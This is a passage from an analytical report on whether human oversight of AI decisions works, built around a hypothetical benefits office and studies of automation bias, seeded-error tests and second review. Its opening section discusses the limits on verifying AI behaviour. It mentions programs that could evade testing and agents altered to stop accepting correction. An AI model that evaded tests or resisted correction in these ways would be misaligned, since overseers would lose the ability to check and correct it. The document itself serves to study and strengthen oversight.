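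The claim that supervision is impossible has some mathematical support, which goes back to Alan Turing's work on whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a verifier could always determine correctly whether any given program would ever misbehave. A programmer could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the result is "safe", and behaves if the result is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

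In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy collected results of this kind and noted which had been proved and under what assumptions. They list a proof that nobody can prevent a superintelligent system from doing harm by recognising its intent in advance. They are more cautious about Yampolskiy's proof that AI is uncontrollable. That proof relies on self-referential paradoxes such as "disobey this order", and covers only explicit control, in which a system takes commands literally. It would also show that people can't control one another, or even themselves. They conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is unattainable but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. An assessor at the benefits office is looking only for a probabilistic guarantee.

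These proofs concern arbitrary AI systems, so a particular system may still be verifiable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no method can verify every possible system, but argues that developers can build systems from components and operations with proven properties. It also proposes a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The filter works for any system that is certain to stop and give an answer, so the paper also proposes limiting the number of steps the system can take. The difficult part, as the paper acknowledges, is defining "unacceptable". The benefits office, for example, can write a filter for missing documents but not for wrongful suspensions in general.

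Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. If a program must never take some forbidden action, watching it run will eventually expose any violation, but no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true.

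Such programs seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Because the programs were random, these figures don't show how often a real AI agent would write one that evades testing, especially if the agent were trying to.

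The theorem applies only if the AI submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must also concern what the code visibly does, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict. The benefits system recommends "pay" or "suspend" and submits no code, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its supervision may still fail if the supervisors lack time or information.

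Recent work on more general systems finds similar limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete and practical to run all at once. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but argues that the prospects for a general procedure to certify open-ended deployment are limited. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no general method can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop accepting correction. Certification is feasible, however, over a fixed, finite period.

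Mitchell and colleagues take a stricter position without relying on a proof: they oppose developing fully autonomous agents and prefer systems over which people keep some control. They compared the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy, from a model that has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They found that risks to people increase with autonomy and saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will improve our understanding of human intelligence and help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a general AI built for those purposes should remain under some human control.

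Their evidence comes from research literature and product marketing, so it identifies kinds of harm but doesn't measure how often they occur. They also don't make clear which systems they would rule out. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. A coding agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach other systems, would be fully autonomous according to the table but perhaps not according to the definition. An assessor would do better to ask what the constraints are and whether they hold.

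*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies to the pessimists that people need not review every action. Restricted permissions, automated checks and independent authorisation can keep consequential activity within limits people can assess, and direct their attention to the decisions that matter most. Manheim and Homewood are similarly hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but doubt that the approach extends to the most advanced AI, which may create risks that nobody has thought of and so nobody can design safeguards against.

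### What to do when a deployment fails the screen

**Hard technical limits** are the natural remedy when people are too slow or can't recognise errors, if someone can specify the limits. Pérez-Acle advises requiring a system to do something observable, because a finite record can confirm that it did. The benefits office could require the system to retrieve a payslip from the past three months before it recommends suspension for excess income. That rule would block the payslip error described earlier without anyone having to define a wrongful suspension. It would also block some correct suspensions, which caseworkers would then have to decide themselves.

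**Delay before effect** gives people more time to act. If suspensions began 14 days after a letter to the claimant, someone with a current payslip could send it in before losing any money, but the office would pay two more weeks of benefit to people who weren't entitled to it. A delay also doesn't give caseworkers more hours, and it relies on claimants reading and understanding the letter.

**Smaller scope** helps when reviewers don't have enough time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisors can handle. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are suspensions. Checking each suspension for 15 minutes takes 375 hours, leaving 105 hours for a random sample of 420 payments. The caseworkers still check 1,920 claims, and if errors are equally common in both groups, they still see only about 19 of the 100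 errors. But they see every wrongful suspension, and the errors they don't see are all in payments. The office would have to stop claiming that a person checks every decision, and accept any legal duties that follow from automating the payments.

**Returning the decision to a person** makes sense when the decision needs judgment that nobody can write down as rules. Deciding a claim from the beginning probably takes at least as long as checking one, so an office that can't afford 21 caseworkers to check every claim can't afford to have people decide every claim either. It could return only the disputed or unusual cases, as long as it can identify them without relying on the system's own confidence score. People make mistakes too, so the office should compare their error rate with the system's before assuming the change is an improvement.

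**No deployment** is the remaining option when none of these remedies works or the organisation won't pay for them. If the benefits office can't fund more caseworkers and refuses to narrow the system's scope or delay suspensions, the assessor has enough evidence to reject the office's claim that people supervise every decision. The assessor should advise the office to stop using the system for suspensions, even if the office can safely keep using it for payments.

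## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Caseworkers who have enough time, documents and authority can still miss a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying both mistakes with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to describe how people pick out a faint signal, such as a tumour on a scan, against a noisy background. For a person supervising an AI system, the signal is an error in the system's output.

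### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

The theory compares the caseworkers' detection rate with their false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject. Both rates depend on how well the caseworkers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones (their sensitivity) and how much evidence of an error they need before they object (their threshold).

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

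d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A caseworker who notices 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct recommendations has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. The formula assumes that the caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about every file, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations. d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves, and when it is 0, the caseworker rejects correct recommendations as often as wrong ones.

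An office that confuses sensitivity with the threshold may choose the wrong remedy. If a manager tells caseworkers to be more suspicious, their threshold falls, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. Showing the payslip beside the recommendation should raise their sensitivity, because it helps them tell the misread files from the others.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs. The assessor first has to choose a standard of fairness, because the same output can be an error under one reasonable standard but not another.

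### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the four caseworkers review all 10,000 recommendations, notice 80% of the errors and wrongly reject 10% of the correct recommendations, and that each objection reverses the recommendation. They correct 80 of the 100 errors but overturn 990 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. With the 20 errors they missed, the office makes 1,010 wrong decisions a month, compared with 100 if it had followed every recommendation.

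To find the break-even point, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. For each claim reviewed, the caseworkers remove p × D errors on average and add (1 − p) × F. They reduce the number of errors only if

F < D × p / (1 − p)

With p at 1% and D at 80%, F must be below about 0.8%, so the caseworkers must wrongly reject fewer than 80 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. If only 0.1% of the software's recommendations were wrong, the limit on F would fall to 0.08%. By this count, review becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

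The caseworkers could respond by objecting only when they are very sure. If their sensitivity stays at 2.12, a higher threshold has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 1% | 42% | 42 | 99 | 157 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 17 | 10 | 93 |

No threshold brings the total below about 93, so caseworkers with this level of sensitivity can do little good wherever they set the threshold. With a d′ of 4, they could catch 82 errors while overturning only 10 correct recommendations. The office needs to give them better information on the screen or more time per file.

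So far, the count has treated all errors as equally harmful. If they aren't, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by the harm from a missed error divided by the harm from a false alarm. Suppose, as before, that 1,500 of the recommendations are suspensions and that 1% of both kinds are wrong. Suppose also that a wrongful suspension does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment. When caseworkers review suspensions, a missed error is a wrongful suspension and a false alarm leads to a wrongful payment, so the break-even false-alarm rate rises to about 8%. When they review payments, the harms are the other way round, so the rate falls to about 0.08%.

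At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the caseworkers would prevent 12 of the 15 wrongful suspensions the software recommended, but they would also stop about 840 payments to people entitled to them. This is a further reason, besides the shortage of hours, to review suspensions and leave most payments unreviewed. Even at this rate, reviewing suspensions would be worthwhile if a wrongful suspension were more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

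The office could also do a full check after each objection instead of automatically reversing the decision. The caseworkers would raise 1,070 objections a month, of which 80, or 7%, would be justified. At 15 minutes each, the full checks would take about 268 of their 480 hours, leaving 1.3 minutes for the first look at each file. At that speed, they would probably catch fewer than 80% of the errors.

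### Rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same pattern with road hazards, baggage images and skin lesions.

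Experts at work have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

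In the clinic, the radiologists also raised fewer false alarms (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. These rates give a d′, a measure of sensitivity, of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. Rarity seems to have raised the radiologists' threshold for flagging a case, and may also have lowered their sensitivity. But rarity was not the only difference between the two settings in Evans and colleagues' study, because the radiologists knew during the session that they were in a study.

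Evans and colleagues write that it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting something very unlikely. The table above supports this, because the highest threshold leaves the fewest wrong decisions when all errors count equally. But such caution is a poor rule where a miss means an untreated cancer or an eviction.

Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. If ten of the benefits office's 100 monthly errors come from old payslips, a caseworker will see that kind in one file out of 1,000. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied players of a screening game. They found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reading a claim differs from scanning a picture, so these percentages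 don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a good overall detection rate can hide a very poor one for a rare kind of error.

### Wrong advice from a machine

People in these experiments searched without advice. A caseworker also sees a recommendation, which may draw them towards the wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

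| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists reacted to supposed AI advice in 2023, but not how often a current system misleads them. Comparing results for right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done unaided, because some would have misread the difficult scans anyway.

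*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline. According to the review, people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. Having to spend several minutes opening a payslip to check one would have that effect.

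Advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity (here, the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked less closely at those scans, and people can't make up for evidence they haven't looked at by lowering their threshold for flagging a problem.

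Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune.

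The most relevant recent experiment for the benefits office is about school marking. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a human colleague or an AI grader. They also randomly varied whether the exercise deserved an 8 or a 2. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, after checking that they resembled mistakes ChatGPT-4o made when marking.

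When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they believed it came from an AI. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Teachers who were younger, highly educated or confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark.

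A wrongful suspension is also a harsh error, so if caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will be most inclined to accept the AI mistakes that hurt claimants most. But the label's effect was small compared with the error that remained. Teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work were still off by 1.39 points, so much of the problem may come from seeing any suggestion at all. Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and may take more care with their own students.

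Studies also differ in what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have given the same answer without the AI, so an assessor should ask for the unaided error rate before attributing the errors to the AI.

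People can also trust an AI system too little. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* discusses "algorithm aversion", in which people prefer a human prediction even after seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. A caseworker with this tendency would raise many false alarms.

### Are people and AI better together?

The break-even calculation compares the reviewed decisions with what the software would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes the same comparison across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in average performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

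The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

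Those experiments used older technology, but newer AI has not reversed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI. They find that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI on its own. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

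*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently did not adopt much of what it got right.

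Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations adopt AI to overcome human imperfections and then put the same imperfect people in charge of it. Software that is right 99% of the time may well outperform a caseworker who decides alone. If it does, then going by these averages, human review will make the decisions worse. But the experiments vary enormously, and their averages don't show whether reviewers prevent the most harmful errors.

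### Do the usual remedies work?

**Explanations** made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and neither did confidence scores. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gains could also come from people following correct advice more often, whereas an assessor needs to know whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't do so consistently and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For example, "Monthly pay exceeds the limit" can accurately state the reason for a suspension without showing that the pay figure came from last year's payslip. If the explanation included the payslip's date, a caseworker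 could see the mistake.

**Warnings** have some support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports the benefit named in its title. But a general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it may mostly lower caseworkers' threshold for overturning any of them. If it raised the false-alarm rate of the caseworkers in the table above from 0.1% to 1%, they would catch 25 more errors and overturn 89 more correct recommendations.

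**Training** has inconsistent effects, according to Sterz and colleagues, and research on rare targets gives some idea of why. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success from scattering known targets among the ordinary ones and telling people afterwards whether they had been right, but mainly for targets of the same kind. Caseworkers who practise on old payslips may therefore get no better at noticing a wrong household size.

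**Deciding before seeing the output** should help people avoid errors if the suggestion causes them. Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Goulas and colleagues tested this, since their participants had the suggestion when they answered. Suppose caseworkers decided the 1,500 claims marked for suspension without seeing the recommendation, and got 5% wrong, independently of the software's mistakes. They would disagree with 14 of the 15 wrong recommendations and 74 of the 1,485 correct ones. A colleague could settle these 88 disagreements in 22 hours, on top of the 375 hours for the original decisions.

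The four caseworkers have enough time for that, but the office would have to mix in other files, or they would know that the software had recommended suspension in every case. They would have time left for only about 300 payments, so they could still guess the recommendation correctly most of the time.

**Dividing the work** may help. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this finding is also exploratory. For instance, the software could extract figures from documents, and caseworkers could phone claimants whose figures don't match.

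### Twelve assumptions to distrust

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is similarly sceptical. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, caseworkers who increase the number of errors from 100 to 1,010 don't provide it, however hard they work. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions it considers flawed, any of which could prove false in the benefits office.

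| Flawed assumption | How it could fail in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Employers adopt a payslip format that the supplier never tested |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It gives a misread payslip a high confidence score |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Caseworkers who see "suspend" look for reasons to suspend |
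| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Caseworkers sign files they have not opened |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Caseworkers fear blame if an override proves wrong |
| People and machines work better together | Review adds more errors than it removes |
| Operators have a proper way to override | The software stores a rejection as a comment |
| Explanations improve oversight | A plausible reason makes a wrong suspension look sound |
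| Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | Caseworkers fix single files while the software keeps misreading payslips |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told them which documents to compare |
| Operators are able to do it | They have under three minutes for a 15-minute check |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Management rewards the number of files closed |

The EDPS illustrates these with real failures. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. These cases show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. That Durham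 officers often followed the tool doesn't prove automation bias either, since they should agree with it when it is right.

The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as though it were deciding on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The benefits office would then have to ask whether it would let the software suspend claims unsupervised. If it wouldn't, it shouldn't let the software suspend them with a caseworker's signature either, unless there is evidence that the caseworkers catch errors.

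### Green's critique and the job-design reply

Ben Green, who reviewed oversight policies in 2022, argues that these policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about a risky algorithm by promising that a person will check it, without having to defend the algorithm itself. The agency can then blame that person if something goes wrong.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that justification. The benefits office would therefore have to measure its caseworkers' detection and false-alarm rates before launch. The proposal depends on reviewers who understand such evidence and are willing to reject a system. A weak review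 board could legitimise a flawed system, just as a signature does.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people do poorly because the job is badly set up. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and trace missed cues to badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* accepts that automation can make people over-reliant and less skilled, but looks for interfaces that would let them supervise well without reducing the automation. The experiments partly support this reply. The radiologists in the Boston hospital missed far fewer of the same cancers when the setting changed, and motivation reduced misses in the 2025 experiments on rare targets. The reply explains the Greek teachers' results less well, because they had all the information they needed in front of them and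 many still left the mark too low.

Job design can at least make review more effective by changing which files people see. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that refers a claim to a person when income records conflict with the declared income. Suppose simple rules of this kind selected 1,000 claims containing 60 of the month's 100 errors. Errors would then make up 6% of the files under review. If reviewers detected 80% of them, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 0.8% to about 5%. A full 15-minute check of each selected claim would take 250 hours in total, which the office has.

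If those checks kept false alarms to 2%, the caseworkers would correct 48 errors and overturn 19 correct recommendations, leaving 71 wrong decisions a month, 40 of them in the 9,000 claims nobody had opened. These figures are guesses until someone measures them, and under Green's proposal the office would have to measure them before it used the software on a real claim.

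## Which tests show whether the supervisors of a deployment are effective?

To find out whether the caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, an assessor can check that the office has made sensible arrangements, or can show the caseworkers known mistakes and count how many they notice. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place these approaches at opposite ends of a scale. At one end, a checklist might cover whether anyone has told supervisors about automation bias, whether they have adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end, supervisors monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

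### Checklists and empirical tests

A checklist is inexpensive to apply, but the benefits office could pass this one within a week by showing its caseworkers a slide about automation bias, running a short course and installing a button. The caseworkers might still catch only 10 of the 100 monthly errors. A longer checklist wouldn't necessarily help, and Langer and colleagues see no natural place to stop, since an auditor could always add items on reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts.

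Supervisors seem to be assessed with checklists more often than software is. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks and classes each as a control (a process or safeguard that should exist) or a test (a measurement of how something performs). Five of its seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but none of its seven checks on human oversight are, even though the paper describes controls and tests as complementary.

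Empirical tests take more resources. Langer and colleagues point out that they require people who know how to run such studies, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. The office can't simply rely on published results because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), many controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

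Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear pass may be more dangerous than an unclear result, because nobody will look further. It would be safer to use the checklist only to fail deployments, as with the four conditions described earlier. If a deployment passes, the assessor should still measure performance, and do so again after a major software update or a change of staff.

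### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that a tester places among real cases to see whether supervisors notice it. The benefits office could run such a test in five steps:

1. The tester lists the kinds of error that matter, such as old payslips, wrong household sizes and missing documents.
2. The tester invents claims containing these errors, each with a wrong recommendation. An experienced caseworker with unlimited time confirms that the errors can be found.
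3. The tester also invents some claims with correct recommendations, so that a caseworker can't do well by rejecting everything.
4. The invented claims enter the normal queue over several weeks, and caseworkers handle them at their normal speed.
5. The tester records each decision and the reason for it, while the payment software blocks any payment or letter.

Airports have long run similar tests on baggage screeners. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, a precedent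 that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) mention in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They propose seeded tests for the people who review the work of AI agents at leading AI companies, and know of no published test of these reviewers.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more of the smuggled items. An increase of one standard deviation in the projected-threat score went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Seeded errors like these can therefore show who is better at the job, or whether a team is improving.

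They are less useful for estimating how many real errors get through. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and 34% were unrealistic by their ratings. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. Unrealistic images made up 65% of those showing loose items in trays but only 8% of those showing bags.

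A seeded payslip in the wrong typeface would cause the same problem in the benefits office, because a caseworker might recognise the fake without noticing the old date. The tester could avoid this by reusing the office's past errors with the claimants' details changed. But the office knows only about errors that somebody found, so these seeds would include too few of the kind people tend to overlook.

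The choice of planted errors also affects the result. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI reviewing systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may be better than these systems at noticing omissions, but a tester who plants only wrong figures won't find out whether they are.

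Litvak did not measure false alarms. Neither did Buser and colleagues, because the airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend judging screeners by measures of sensitivity such as d′ rather than by the hit rate alone. The invented claims with correct recommendations would let the office do this.

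### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the caseworkers catch all 29 errors in a test. If their true detection rate were 90%, they would have only a 4.7% chance of doing so (0.9^29), and a lower rate would make the chance even smaller. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. For any other detection rate D, the number of errors they would need to catch without a miss is ln(0.05) / ln(D), rounded up.

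| Detection rate the test should support | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The assessor has to choose the row and column before the test. If an office stops after 29 errors when the team catches them all, but continues to 46 after one miss, a team that catches 90% of errors has a 7% chance of passing. Even a good team can easily fail, since caseworkers who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching all 29.

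When a team misses some errors, as most will, the assessor should report a range for its detection rate. If the caseworkers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 71% to 87%. If they catch 23 of 29, almost the same proportion, the interval is roughly 60% to 90%.

These figures assume that the caseworkers' results on different errors are independent and that the seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones. They also describe the team rather than any one person. When four caseworkers share 29 errors, each gets seven or eight, and catching all seven supports only the claim that a caseworker detects at least 65% of errors.

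Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 projected threats per screener, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took an average of 214 threats each. At 29 seeded errors a month, the office would need more than a year to give each caseworker 100, so it shouldn't discipline anyone over the results of a single test.

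Seeding also makes errors more common. If the caseworkers properly check 1,920 claims a month, as calculated earlier, about 19 of those contain real errors. Adding 29 seeded claims brings the total to 48 errors in 1,949 claims and raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%. People notice a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test may raise the detection rate it is meant to measure.

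Airports welcome this effect and seed continuously, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. The benefits office could do the same, but the detection rate might not hold after seeding stopped. To estimate how caseworkers do without seeding, the office could spread the 29 errors over six months, which would raise the share of errors to only about 1.2%.

### Blind second review

A blind second review can find mistakes the software actually makes, including ones a tester would not have thought to seed. An experienced colleague decides a claim again without seeing the software's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement.

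Missed errors are hard to find because they are rare. If the caseworkers notice 80% of the 19 real errors in the claims they check, they miss about four, among nearly 1,900 recommendations they accepted. Rechecking 200 of these at random would take 50 hours and would probably find none of the four. Even if the caseworkers had missed every error that month, a random sample of 200 claims would contain no errors about one time in seven. A small second review that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that supervision works.

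The office learns much more about overrides from a second review. Suppose the caseworkers reject 34 recommendations in a month, 15 of them wrong and 19 correct. Rechecking all 34 takes eight and a half hours and shows that the caseworkers added four more errors than they removed. The second reviewer should also get some claims where the caseworker agreed with the software. Otherwise, the reviewer would know that a caseworker had rejected every recommendation in the set.

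*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies. The companies would track defects in random samples of AI-generated work and record how severe each defect was, how long it took to surface, and whether a person had reviewed the work. Defects can rise even if reviewers are as careful as before. If a software update doubled the benefits system's errors, caseworkers who still caught 80% of them would miss twice as many.

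As with the double check of biometric matches, a second reviewer adds little if both people are misled by the same thing, such as a payslip format that nobody in the office recognises.

### Override rates and review times

The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log every override and the reason for it. The override rate is easy to calculate from such a log but hard to interpret. With p, D and F as before (the share of wrong recommendations, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate), it equals

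p × D + (1 − p) × F

The log gives only the total number of overrides, correct and mistaken together. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a team that overrides 80% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the correct ones has about the same total override rate, 1.8%, as a team that overrides 20% of the wrong ones and 1.6% of the correct ones. The office has to recheck the overrides to tell these teams apart.

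According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions. This inference is reasonable once the operator has handled enough cases. If the machine gets 1% of claims wrong, a caseworker has a 61% chance of having seen no errors after 50 claims, but only a 5% chance after 300.

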